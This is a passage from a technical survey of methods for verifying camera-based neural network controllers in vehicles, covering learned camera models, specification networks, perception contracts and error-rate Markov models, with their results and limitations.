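Habeeb and colleagues cite an experiment by Fremont and colleagues in which 93.3% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track. This supports using simulation to find faults, but about one in fifteen safe results did not carry over. A proof that every simulated run is safe would not correct that kind of mismatch.

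Engineers can make the premise more plausible by changing the setting to fit the model, as chip designers did when they built circuits whose voltages could be described as bits. Habeeb and colleagues also verify a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line through a fixed site. Suppose the robot's camera pointed straight down at a matt floor, lit by its own lamp and surrounded by a skirt that kept out daylight. The scene would then vary in only a few ways: the offset and angle of the line, the brightness of the lamp and perhaps the wear of the paint. Engineers could place the robot at measured positions and check whether the images lie in the predicted boxes. A hand-written model might well be good enough for such a camera.

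A runway is a less certain case. International standards fix the shape of its markings, which makes it far easier to model than a street, but nobody controls the snow, the low sun or the rubber that tyres leave on the paint. The system would have to notice when an image no longer fits the model. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether their camera could have produced a given image, although they can easily check whether the image lies in one of the boxes. That check can mislead, because a skid mark that looks like a centreline may produce an image that lies in the box for a different position.

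## Using learned models to stand in for the world or for a concept

Hand-written optical models can describe painted lines on a road or a fixed set of triangles. For scenes that nobody can describe this way, researchers have trained a second network on examples and used it in place of a written definition. Some train this network to imitate the camera, and others train it to recognise a concept in a requirement, such as a stop sign. A trained network is a formula, so a verifier can analyse it together with the network under test.

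### A generator for the taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues' analysis of the taxiing Cessna uses a learned model in place of the camera. They collected 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, each from a random position and heading on one 200-metre stretch of runway. They cropped each picture, converted it to greyscale and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels, the input size of the aircraft's perception network.

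They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator produces pictures, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the simulator's. The generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as the simulator's. Here the generator takes the aircraft's state s and two numbers z, called latent variables, which replace the surroundings e, and it outputs a picture ĉ(s, z). At a fixed s, the pictures differ mainly in how far along the runway the aircraft is, which determines where the dashes of the centreline appear.

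Most verifiers could handle only simple layered networks, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller generator to copy the first one's pictures. They also tried training a small generator directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to draw only the gaps between the dashes. This is a common failure in which a generator produces only a few kinds of picture that get past the discriminator.

Together, the generator, the perception network and the steering law form a single function from four numbers to a steering angle. Without the generator, the verifier would have to handle 128 pixel values, and somebody would have to specify which combinations look like a runway.

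The cell-by-cell analysis of the closed loop used 16,384 cells, with 128 divisions each for position and heading, and the range of steering angles in each cell covered all permitted values of z. Katz and colleagues proved two things about the aircraft with this generator as its camera:

- It stays on the runway, which extends 10 metres to each side of the centreline, if it starts anywhere on it with a fairly small heading error. The inconclusive starting cells on the runway are near an edge, with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn.
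- If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

Later papers report that the aircraft converges but give different times. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) report 20 seconds for the original method in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) got 22 seconds when they used that method as a baseline in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*.

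### How well the generator covers the simulator

To find out how well the generator's pictures represent the simulator's, Katz and colleagues took each training image xᵢ, with its state sᵢ, and computed its distance to the closest generated picture:

dᵢ = min ‖xᵢ − ĉ(sᵢ, z)‖ over all permitted z.

Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1, though the difference is usually spread over the whole image. The generator's recall is the share of images whose distance dᵢ is at most a chosen r. The generator that copied the larger one had clearly higher recall than the one trained directly against the discriminator. In the copying generator's worst match, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle.

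Recall is a good way to compare generators, but it gives the proof only limited support. The proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and hardly any simulator image is identical to one of them. To cover a simulator image at distance r from a generated one, the verifier would have to let every generated image change by up to r. Katz and colleagues leave this combination of generator and noise to future work. They also measured recall on the training images, so the result doesn't show how well the generator matches new simulator images or real photographs.

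Each latent variable initially ranged from −1 to 1. The first verification results showed that the generator often drew pictures with artefacts near the ends of this range, so Katz and colleagues narrowed it to between −0.8 and 0.8. They report that recall did not get much worse. With the narrower range, the published guarantees cover only 64% of the original square of latent values.

This correction was reasonable, since pictures with artefacts can cause false alarms about things no camera would see. But the sign example allows no such correction, because its concrete states are always the integers. With a generator, the analyst chooses the concrete domain, and can do so after seeing which choice lets the proof succeed. If the range is too narrow, it leaves out pictures that the camera does take, which makes the analysis unsound without changing how the proof looks.

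For a braking car, Cai and colleagues use a generator with four latent variables, each between −0.01 and 0.01. These variables have no physical unit, so nobody can tell from the range whether it covers rain.

### Larger images and faster control

The braking car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. Its state is its distance from that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres per second. Cai and colleagues divide these states into 10,000 cells. The controller acts 20 times a second. When they analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even with the obstacle far away and the car almost stationary. A slow car moves much less than the width of a cell in one step, but the model rounds its new position outwards to whole cells. The model therefore includes a run in which the car moves one cell closer at every step until it crashes.

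To reduce this error, Cai and colleagues joined several steps into one large network and rounded only at the end. With three steps joined, they proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. Slowing the controller to 10 actions a second also cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, although the car braked slightly worse.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found the same pattern in the taxiing aircraft. They could verify 90% of the cells when the controller steered once a second, 76% at ten times a second and none at a hundred. They then analysed continuous steering by replacing the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, and verified 83% of the cells. But existing verifiers could neither confirm nor refute the margins for around 80% of the cells, so the result is not yet a complete proof.

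In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett settled every cell of the braking problem for the generator that Cai and colleagues had used, by combining several methods, including one that works backwards from the crash states.

| Stand-in for the camera | Work | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided |
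|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| the same | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The result in the second row took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The result is complete, but it applies to a generator that imitates the simulator poorly. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the grey generator scores 0.449 against simulator pictures it was not trained on. It gets the average brightness right but loses the structure of the scene.

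Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained a different stand-in, which they call a stochastic world model. It scores 0.713 in grey and 0.823 in colour, with far fewer parameters than the generators. Its latent variables are physical quantities with stated ranges that describe conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can at least see which conditions a proof covers. They fitted the model only to images, without tuning it to the controller or the verifier. They state that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera.

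The colour result also required replacing the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify. The replacement misjudges the distance by 38 centimetres on average, compared with 17 for a network of the original type and size. But in about ten hours of computing, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and only 10 with the more accurate network.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the latent variables, so each state gives exactly one picture. This made the bounds on how well the system meets its requirement between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Some of that gain comes from giving up soundness, because a model with one picture per state cannot represent a change in the weather.

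They also argue that a stand-in for the camera only needs to match it in what the controller responds to. They train the model partly to reproduce the camera's pictures and partly to make the controller act as it would on the real ones. When they gave the second aim a thousand times its usual weight, the pictures became up to 10.8 times less accurate than those from a model trained without it, yet the simulated runs still matched. They say the model then fits the controller rather than the camera. If engineers change the controller, they can no longer rely on the model.

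### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

A generator has to learn both what the scene contains and how a camera pictures it. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods that learn only the scene. A Gaussian splat represents the scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs. Software adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and opacities until computed views match photographs. To draw a new view, a program projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends their colours. A neural radiance field is a network that gives the colour and density at any point in space. A program adds these up along the ray through each pixel. In both cases, the step from scene to image is an explicit procedure that a verifier can analyse.

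Ji and colleagues compute a lower and an upper limit on the colour of every pixel over a range of camera positions and angles. These limits are similar to the interval images that Habeeb and colleagues compute for scenes of triangles. An earlier version by Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) shows the limits for a camera that moves 10 centimetres sideways as a dark and a bright image of a toy bulldozer.

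The blending step shows why good limits take some work. Along one ray, let aᵢ be the opacity of the i-th point and cᵢ its colour, counting from the front. That point adds aᵢcᵢ to the pixel, multiplied by (1 − aⱼ) for every point j in front of it. The same opacity therefore appears in many terms of the sum. A program that bounds each term separately may treat an opacity as high in one term and low in another. In an example with five points, it concludes that the brightness lies between 0.780 and 1.029, although no brightness can exceed 1. Ji and colleagues instead start at the back with b = 0 and repeat

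b ← aᵢcᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)b

up to the front point, so that they deal with each opacity in a single step. This gives limits of 0.826 and 0.926. In 10,000 random trials, the brightness ranged from 0.831 to 0.922.

The method handles scenes of up to a million blobs, though the rendered images are at most 160 by 160 pixels in the main tests. Ji and colleagues then passed the limits to other networks. In one test, a camera circles an aeroplane at a distance of 40 metres while a classifier names the object. They divided the circle into 62,832 intervals, each about 4 millimetres of camera movement, and took 19 hours to prove the classifier right throughout 74.5% of them. The figure was 76.7% for a car and 31.9% for a truck. When they only sampled views, the classifier was right in 96.0%, 96.3% and 71.8% of the intervals, so much of the shortfall may come from loose limits. They also certified an object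 detector in 42% to 80% of intervals. For a network that estimates position, they proved the error to be within 20% in 22% to 70% of intervals.

All of this assumes, as Ji and colleagues say, that the reconstructed scene accurately represents reality. The blobs reproduce a place as it looked when it was photographed, so a proof about an airport reconstructed on a dry day does not cover the same airport under snow. The method accepts ranges for the scene as well as the camera, but the main experiments vary only the camera.

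### Learning the concept

In the taxiing example, α is easy to define because the intended report follows from the aircraft's measured position. For a concept such as "stop sign", α would be undefined even with a perfect model of the camera. In such cases, researchers have trained a network t to recognise the concept in images and then used t to state the requirement.

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) applies this idea to a network from the carmaker Audi that takes images of the road and outputs where the car should go next. One requirement is that the output should never be far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. Nobody can write "bends strongly to the right" as a condition on pixels, so people labelled example images, and the researchers used the labels to train a small classifier, t, to detect such bends from the values in one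 of the network's last layers. A solver then searched for values in that layer for which t detects a strong right bend and the network's output is far to the left.

The solver also needs limits on the values that the layer can take. Limits computed from all possible images are sound, but they led to counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without any texture. The researchers instead used the range of values that occurred in the training data, which came from one section of a German motorway. The proof therefore holds only while the values stay within that range, and a monitor in the car has to check that they do. Under this condition, the researchers proved the requirement about steering far left, but they could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on when the road bends to the right.

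Some concepts could not be learned this way. A classifier for traffic in the adjacent lanes did little better than chance. The paper's explanation is that a network trained only to choose a path has already discarded information it does not need for that task by the time it reaches its last layers.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, train t as a separate network that takes in the image itself, and call it a specification network. A requirement for a car then reads

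if t(x) = "stop sign", then h(x) = "decelerate",

where h is the network that drives the car. A solver translates both networks into equations and looks for an image that breaks the rule. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could supply such networks as official references.

Xie and colleagues tried the method with very small networks on handwritten digits and on traffic signs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. The rule was that whenever t recognises a particular digit or sign, h must name it correctly. The solver proved the rule in every traffic-sign test and found a counterexample in every digit test except one, which ran out of time. They attribute the success on traffic signs to the low resolution. Anyone using the method should also check that t sometimes answers "yes", because otherwise the rule holds trivially.

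A learned network can also describe which images are realistic. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, usually badly if the image is unlike its training data. They then required h to be confident only on images that the autoencoder rebuilds well. The counterexamples to this rule looked like digits, whereas those found without the autoencoder were mostly random noise.

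Vision-language models, which are trained on captioned images and can score how well an image fits a phrase, could make such rules easier to write. An engineer could type "a stop sign partly covered by leaves" rather than collect images and train a new network. The model's scores would still determine which images the phrase covers, whether or not the engineer would agree.

If t reports a stop sign where there is none, the rule constrains h unnecessarily, and the proof may fail needlessly. If t misses a real stop sign, the rule doesn't constrain h on that image, and h may drive on without contradicting the proof. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* therefore gives only a statistical guarantee when t is imperfect, and the strength of that guarantee depends on how often t misses the concept. An engineer can also lower the score at which t answers "yes", which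 reduces misses but causes more false alarms, as over-approximation usually does.

### The regress

All these proofs relate a network to a stand-in, and somebody still has to relate the stand-in to the world. With a learned camera, the proof shows that

h(ĉ(s, z)) ∈ M(s) for all s and all permitted z.

To conclude that the network is sound with the real camera, it would be enough to add that

for all s and e, some permitted z gives ĉ(s, z) = c(s, e).

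This added claim also covers every state and refers to c, which has no formal definition, so the argument against a soundness proof applies to it too. An engineer could train a third network to assess whether the generator's pictures are complete and realistic, but that network's outputs would need their own soundness claim.

Using a learned concept leaves the problem almost unchanged, because the added claim that t outputs "yes" for every image of a real stop sign is itself a soundness claim about a perception network. Anyone who could establish this claim could use t to operate the brakes at stop signs and would not need to prove anything about h there. The proof about h would matter only if t were unsuitable for the car, for instance because it was too slow.

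The chain can already be long in practice. In the taxiing study, the simulator stands in for the runway, the first generator for the simulator, and the smaller generator for the first. Only the last link connects two formulas, so a verifier could check only that one. A link between two formulas can still fail. Xie and colleagues used a solver to check whether pairs of networks trained separately for the same task always agree to within a small margin, and it found a counterexample for every pair.

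Researchers in this field, including Cai and colleagues, accept that a system that is safe with the generator may not be safe in the real world. Cai and colleagues present their method as going beyond simulation and testing.

### Faults that both networks share

Stand-ins can be useful despite the regress if each new claim is less doubtful than the one before. That may be the case, partly because two networks can have different faults. Suppose that h fails to brake for snow-covered stop signs. If t recognises them, the rule is false for those images, so no proof can succeed, and the solver may give the engineers a counterexample. A proof can succeed despite this fault only if t misses the same signs. Hypothetically, if t had a one in fifty chance of sharing any given fault, attempting the proof would reveal a problem in 49 cases out of 50.

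This is why Xie and colleagues advise training t on different data from h, and preferably with a different design. They do not test whether this gives t and h different faults. Two data sets from the same dry region would both lack snow, even if they shared no examples.

The classifier for bends in the road is much less independent, because it takes its inputs from the network it helps to check. If the network's early layers fail to register a bend, the classifier will probably miss it too and output "no". The proof then leaves out the images in which the network is most likely to steer the wrong way.

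Learned cameras can also share faults with the networks they test. If a simulator never draws skid marks, a perception network trained on it cannot learn about them. A generator trained on the same simulator cannot produce them either, so the proof will not reveal the weakness.

### A claim that is easier to test

The other reason is that a claim about a stand-in can be easier to test than a claim about a whole run. Suppose the taxiing controller receives one picture a second for 16 seconds, and each time the camera could produce any of ten kinds of picture. A single starting position then leads to 10¹⁶ possible sequences, far too many to try. A tester who checks the generator needs to try only the ten kinds of picture at each position, and the proof then covers every sequence.

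Testers can also run these tests without putting the aircraft at risk. They can place it at a measured position, take a photograph and compute the distance to the closest generated picture. With a reconstructed scene, they can check whether the photograph lies within the computed limits. Physical latent variables make the test more specific, because testers can compare the model and the camera under the same lighting. If the model was not tuned to one controller, the results can also support proofs about other controllers.

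Such tests support the claim only for conditions like those tested. The main studies of learned camera models have not yet tested them against a real camera. Katz et al. and Akinwande et al. both compared their models with simulator images, and Akinwande et al. name training on real camera data as a next step.

The proof may also not require a generator that imitates whole pictures. The generator for the taxiing aircraft has to reproduce 128 pixel values accurately, but the steering law uses only two numbers, the estimated position and heading. A tester with a surveyed runway can compare those two numbers with the true ones without any model of the camera.

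## Perception contracts, which split soundness into a proved half and a tested half

A tester who compares a network's reports with true positions must know how large an error the vehicle can tolerate. A perception contract sets that limit by choosing the permitted reports M(s) to meet two conditions. Let R be a set of safe states that the vehicle should never leave, and let E be the surroundings in which engineers intend to use the vehicle. As before, g is the controller and f is the equations of motion.

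- Conformance: h(c(s, e)) ∈ M(s) for every s in R and every e in E.
- Correctness: f(s, g(z)) ∈ R for every s in R and every report z in M(s).

Suppose the vehicle starts in a state s in R. By conformance, the network's report lies in M(s). By correctness, the controller's response to any such report leaves the vehicle in R. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the vehicle never leaves R. The surroundings may change, provided they stay in E.

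Correctness involves only f, g, M and R. All four have formal definitions, so a solver can check the condition for every state. Conformance also involves c, which has no formal definition, so Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, test conformance on labelled images. The proof of correctness still assumes that the equations of motion allow everything the real vehicle can do, including any skidding on a wet road.

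### A vehicle that corrects half its offset

A vehicle is d metres from a centreline and must keep |d| at 1 or less. At each step the controller moves it back by half the reported offset y, so the next offset is

d′ = d − 0.5y.

With exact reports, the offset halves at every step. If y may differ from d by up to ε, the next offset can be as large as 0.5|d| + 0.5ε. This is at most 1 exactly when

ε ≤ 2 − |d|.

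| True offset (m) | Largest permitted error (m) | Worst next offset after an error of 1.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.10 |

An error of 1.3 metres is harmless when the vehicle's offset is 0.5 metres. At 0.9 metres, the same error can produce a reported offset of −0.4 metres, which places the vehicle on the wrong side of the line. The controller then moves the vehicle 0.2 metres further out, to 1.1 metres, which is outside the safe set.

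The contract M(d) therefore contains every report within 2 − |d| of the true offset. This limit comes from the controller and the safety requirement, and a network's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it meets the limit. For example, a network that errs by up to 1.3 metres within half a metre of the line and by at most 0.3 metres farther out satisfies the contract. A network that may err by 1.05 metres anywhere has a smaller maximum error but violates the contract, because the limit is below 1.05 metres at offsets above 0.95 metres.

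This contract is also stricter than it needs to be. At d = 0.9, the vehicle stays safe for every report from −0.2 to 3.8, so the reported offset could be 2.9 metres too high but only 1.1 metres too low. A wider, lopsided M would be easier for the network to satisfy, and the correctness proof would still succeed, but M would be harder to write down when the state has several dimensions.

### Contracts for a car and a farm robot

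Hsieh, Li and colleagues built contracts of this kind for two simulated vehicles in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), which develops the method of the 2021 preprint *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. One vehicle is a small electric car in a lane 4 metres wide. It uses LaneNet, a published network, to find lane markings, and other software to calculate its heading and distance from the lane centre from those markings. The other vehicle is a farm robot that drives between rows of crops 0.76 metres apart.

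For the car, they considered positions up to 1.2 metres from the lane centre and headings up to 15 degrees off, and divided these into 40, 80 or 160 cells. They built M for each cell in two steps:

1. Fit a linear formula that predicts the network's report from the true values. This gives the centre of M(s) and allows for systematic bias, such as reports that usually come out too far left.
2. Use an optimisation solver to find the distance from that centre to the nearest report that would make the controller break the requirement. Set the radius of M(s) just below this distance.

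The data determine the set's location and the safety requirement its size. Computing the set took about seven to ten seconds per cell. The set is correct by construction, but the construction does not guarantee that the network conforms to it.

To measure conformance, Hsieh and colleagues collected at least 300 test images for each cell and computed the share of reports that fell inside M. They call this share "precision", but "conformance rate" is less confusing, because "precision" can also mean how few impossible behaviours a model includes, which this share does not measure. They calculate with 90% confidence that a cell's true rate is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, under sampling assumptions that a later section examines.

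The rate exceeded 90% in several cells of the finest division. It rose when the cells were smaller, and when the tests covered only two-lane roads rather than two-, four- and six-lane roads. Near the lane centre, where the car is safest, the rate was close to zero.

This odd result arises because Hsieh and colleagues required that the car's combined error in position and heading never grow from one step to the next. In the example of the halved offset, this requirement means 0.5|d| + 0.5ε ≤ |d|, or ε ≤ |d|. A vehicle 1 centimetre from the line would need a report accurate to within 1 centimetre. In some cells even the centre of the fitted set would have broken the requirement, so M was empty. An empty set trivially meets the correctness condition because it contains no reports to check, so someone who reads only the correctness proof could mistake a useless contract for a good one.

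When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the combined error stay below a fixed limit, the low rates disappeared near the centre but remained where the car was far out and pointing further outwards, the states that are actually dangerous. The farm robot showed a similar pattern in tests on five kinds of field, three with corn and two with tobacco at different stages of growth.

They then used CBMC, a model checker for C programs, on the car's control code. They replaced the camera and network with a function that may return any member of M(s), and CBMC verified that the code meets the requirement for every member. This check is worthwhile because code can differ from the formula it implements. For instance, the steering formula contains a division, and the C version calls a library function that avoids dividing by zero.

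### Learning a contract from examples

A ball around a fitted centre often leaves out safe reports. Astorga and colleagues wanted contracts of whatever shape would contain every safe report in the training data. They studied the same two vehicles, with 24,144 simulated images for the car and 7,733 for the robot. For each image, a solver determined whether the controller's response to the report would preserve the requirement.

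A learning program then proposed a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the true and reported values, that accepted all the safe examples and rejected the unsafe ones. The solver searched for a true state and a report that the tree would accept together but that would lead the controller to break the requirement. If it found such a pair, the program added it to the unsafe examples and learned a new tree.

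For a car travelling at 2.5 to 3 metres per second, this produced a contract in all 40 cells when the requirement tolerated small errors near the lane centre. When the speed was constant and the requirement was strict, so that the error could never grow, it produced one in 31 cells. For the robot, it produced one in all 25 cells.

One of the learned contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and turned 6 to 9 degrees towards it. It accepts any report that places the car further from the centre, and turned less towards it, than it really is. It limits errors in the opposite direction, which could make the controller steer too little. The contract is lopsided for the same reason as the widest contract for the halved offset. Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could have written this contract by looking at the network's errors.

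They also compared their contracts with the balls of Hsieh and colleagues. On average, the balls contained 95% of the safe training reports in the 30 cells where every training image was safe, and 51% in the other ten. The learned contracts contained practically all of them in both groups. However, they took about 95 seconds per cell to learn, compared with five for the balls.

The proved half of this work has a small gap. The solver approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns false counterexamples, which the contract already excludes. When it returned only these, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract, and they acknowledge that they have not strictly proved correctness in those cases.

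### Finding the conditions in which a contract holds

Both studies fixed the environment in advance. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead search for environments in which a contract can succeed. Their main example is an aircraft that begins its approach over 2 kilometres from touchdown, at a height of about 120 metres. A network locates known points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that get smaller towards the runway.

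Their algorithm learns the centre and radius of M(s) from data, with the radius large enough to include a chosen share of the sampled reports. It then computes every position the aircraft could reach if the controller received any report in M(s). If any of these positions lie outside the boxes, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions, discards the lighting conditions in which the network errs most, and learns a new contract for what remains. They applied the same algorithm to a drone that flies through a sequence of gates.

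| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | ambient light, angle of the sun | ambient light, fog |
| Target conformance rate | 90% | 70% |
| Measured conformance rate | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Simulated flights that met the requirement in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Simulated flights that broke it in rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The conditions rejected for the aircraft included very dim and very bright light, as expected. They also included nearly normal ambient light with the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the points it needed. With the sun at the same angle and much less ambient light, the system worked reliably because the sun made up for the dimness. A tester who varied one factor at a time could easily have missed this interaction.

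The algorithm can also return a counterexample. When Li and colleagues allowed starting heights from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122, the algorithm found starting positions and lighting conditions for which all 30 simulated flights violated the requirement.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends this work by replacing the requirement that the aircraft stay inside fixed boxes with one based on a Lyapunov function, a number computed from the state that works like a distance from the planned path. This number must keep falling, whichever report in M(s) the controller receives, until the aircraft is within 3.6 metres of the path. The proof then shows that deviations stay bounded and that the aircraft recovers from them. The algorithm found suitable contracts both for rendered images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and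 O'Hare airports with varying light and snow, though conformance is still checked only on samples.

### Proving safety from a condition that fails

In Astorga and colleagues' study, the network makes errors on some of the training images that lead the car off the road. For ten of the 40 cells, a correct contract exists but the network demonstrably breaks it. The theorem that conformance and correctness together give safety is still true, but it does not guarantee this car's safety in those cells.

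The theorem still implies that if the vehicle leaves R, and the equations of motion and the controller's code are as described, then at least one earlier report lay outside M. Engineers investigating a simulated crash can look for that report, and they know that an error the contract allows cannot have caused the crash by itself.

The landing experiment shows that a high conformance rate does not establish a safety guarantee, and that violations do not necessarily make a landing unsafe. The 30 simulated flights in accepted conditions produced roughly 30,000 reports, of which 29,590 (98.6%) lay inside the contract. The rest amount to about 14 violations per flight on average, so the theorem's premise was probably false for most of the flights. All 30 still landed within the required boxes, and 29 stayed within the positions the algorithm had computed.

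The likely explanation is that a report just outside M may still be harmless, since M need not contain every safe report, and that the controller can often correct the effect of one bad report when the next good one arrives. The theorem includes neither effect, and both would help much less if the violations came together, as they would on an approach into several seconds of glare. In the example of the halved offset, a single bad report at 0.9 metres is enough to put the vehicle outside the safe set. A rate per image therefore can't be converted into a rate per flight without further assumptions, and Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading their figures as the probability that the car is safe.

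Violations do matter in other tests. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) took 45 simulated driving scenarios in which perception errors had led to unsafe behaviour. They inverted a contract to find the true states that could have produced each report, and this prevented 33 of the failures (a later section covers this use of contracts in operation). They suggest that the other 12 remained because the contract, which they had learned from data, did not fully conform to the perception system's behaviour.

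The conformance condition is also slightly too simple for systems whose reports depend on more than the current state and surroundings. The drone's software, for example, combines each new image with what it inferred from earlier ones. Li and colleagues dealt with this by sampling along the planned path, where the history resembles that of a real flight. Their contract may not hold for a drone that reaches the same position by another route.

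### Who chooses the surroundings

Every conformance rate depends on which conditions are tested and how often each one appears. Hsieh and colleagues sampled evenly from three types of road and two kinds of light, day and dawn. They could have sampled mostly at dawn instead, which would have changed the rates even with the same car. The preprint notes that it may be complicated to argue which conditions are more likely in the real world.

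The effect can be large, even with the same network and contract. For the aircraft, the rate was 92.4% on the samples used to build the contract and 98.6% on the simulated flights. For the drone, the rates were 72.4% and 93.6%. Li and colleagues also used the same samples to fit each contract and measure its rate, but the inequality behind their confidence figures requires a contract fixed beforehand. With 40,000 samples for the aircraft, this may make little difference, but a separate test set would show whether it does.

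Choosing the weights is easier than deciding which conditions to list. Li and colleagues' algorithm found the problem with glare because someone had included the angle of the sun as one of its two variables. It could not have found a problem with skid marks, which neither variable describes. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their work relies on experts to prescribe the dominant factors. Experts can prescribe only the factors they think of, which was also the difficulty with the moon over Thule.

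Removing conditions from E until the contract succeeds is legitimate if the aircraft stays on the ground in those conditions. It also gives operators more useful guidance than a general warning about bad weather. But somebody has to recognise the excluded conditions before take-off or during the approach. "Ambient light between 0.95 and 1.1" is a simulator setting, so a pilot would need an instrument that measures the corresponding quantity at a real airport.

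### Why a tested half is still worth having

The best defence of perception contracts is that they give testers a specific requirement to check. LaneNet came with no accuracy requirement, and no single requirement could have been right for every vehicle that might use it. With a contract, a tester can take one image and its true position and decide whether the network's report is acceptable for this car. The contract also keeps engineers from demanding more accuracy than the vehicle needs. As the roboticist Luca Carlone said in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, "You don't need perfect perception".

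Testing reports against a contract can also reveal faults that test drives miss. In one of Astorga and colleagues' examples, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but the network detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one, so the controller fails to steer right. This breaks the requirement at higher speed but not at low speed, where a tester who only watched the car would see nothing wrong. The contract has to be correct for every speed in the model, so it rejects the report even during a slow drive.

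The split saves work when a system changes. If engineers retrain the network, the correctness proof still holds and they need only repeat the conformance tests. If they replace the controller, they have to prove correctness again, and perhaps find a new M, but they can reuse the images and the network's outputs. If they had tested complete drives instead, they would have to repeat those tests in both cases.

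These benefits depend on knowing the true state for every test image. A simulator provides it automatically, which is one reason the experiments with the car, the farm robot, the aircraft and the drone all measured conformance on simulated images. On a real road or runway, someone has to install sensors that measure the vehicle's position independently of the camera. Few sites have these sensors, and a tester who wants images of a low sun on wet tarmac has to wait until those conditions occur.

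## Replacing the network with its measured error rates

A perception contract guarantees safety only while every report satisfies it, and in the landing experiment some did not. Engineers can instead measure how often the network makes each kind of error and calculate how often those errors would combine to cause an accident.

To do this, they remove the camera and the network from the model and put a table of probabilities in their place. The surroundings e now vary at random, and the table lists, for every true state s and every report z,

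P(z | s) = the probability that h(c(s, e)) = z.

Filling in the table takes only labelled images and the network's outputs on them. Nobody has to write down c or analyse the network's weights. The table's size depends on the number of states and reports, so a large network is no harder to model than a small one.

### From test images to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, using 11,108 labelled images from their industrial partner. They sorted the true and reported values into the five position bands and three heading bands described earlier. A table of true values against reported ones is called a confusion matrix, and this is the one for heading:

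| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The first row covers 7,035 images in which the aircraft points straight, so the estimated probability of a correct report is 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. The same division gives 0.304 for a false "left" and 0.021 for a false "right". The network recognises a left heading 95.7% of the time but a right heading only 51.6% of the time, perhaps because of where the camera is mounted. In a second table, for position, the network reports the correct band for 62.4% of the images.

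These tables, the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight. The controller turns right if the network reports "centre, pointing left", which it does with probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. A few other wrong reports also cause a right turn and raise the total probability to 0.266. The controller correctly goes straight with probability 0.614 and turns left with probability 0.121.

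The probabilistic model checker PRISM calculates the chance that the chain ever exceeds each of the partner's two safety limits, 8 metres from the centreline and 35 degrees of heading error. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the results as graphs, but they also print the model, so anyone can multiply out its probabilities. Over three moves, almost all the risk of leaving the taxiway comes from one sequence of errors. The aircraft turns right off the line (probability 0.266), carries straight on into the outermost band (0.199), and carries straight on again (0.172). Multiplied together, these give a 0.9% chance. The chance of turning too far is 1.7%. Over 29 moves, the chance of leaving the taxiway grows to about 21%, and the chance of turning too far to about 25%.

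These figures don't predict how a real aircraft would perform, and are more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for deciding whether either is safe enough. In the model, a single turn carries the aircraft from the centre band into the next one, which makes every wrong turn serious. The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent. The short runs are more relevant because a separate planner sets the waypoints and this controller only steers from one to the next.

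### Intervals and empty cells

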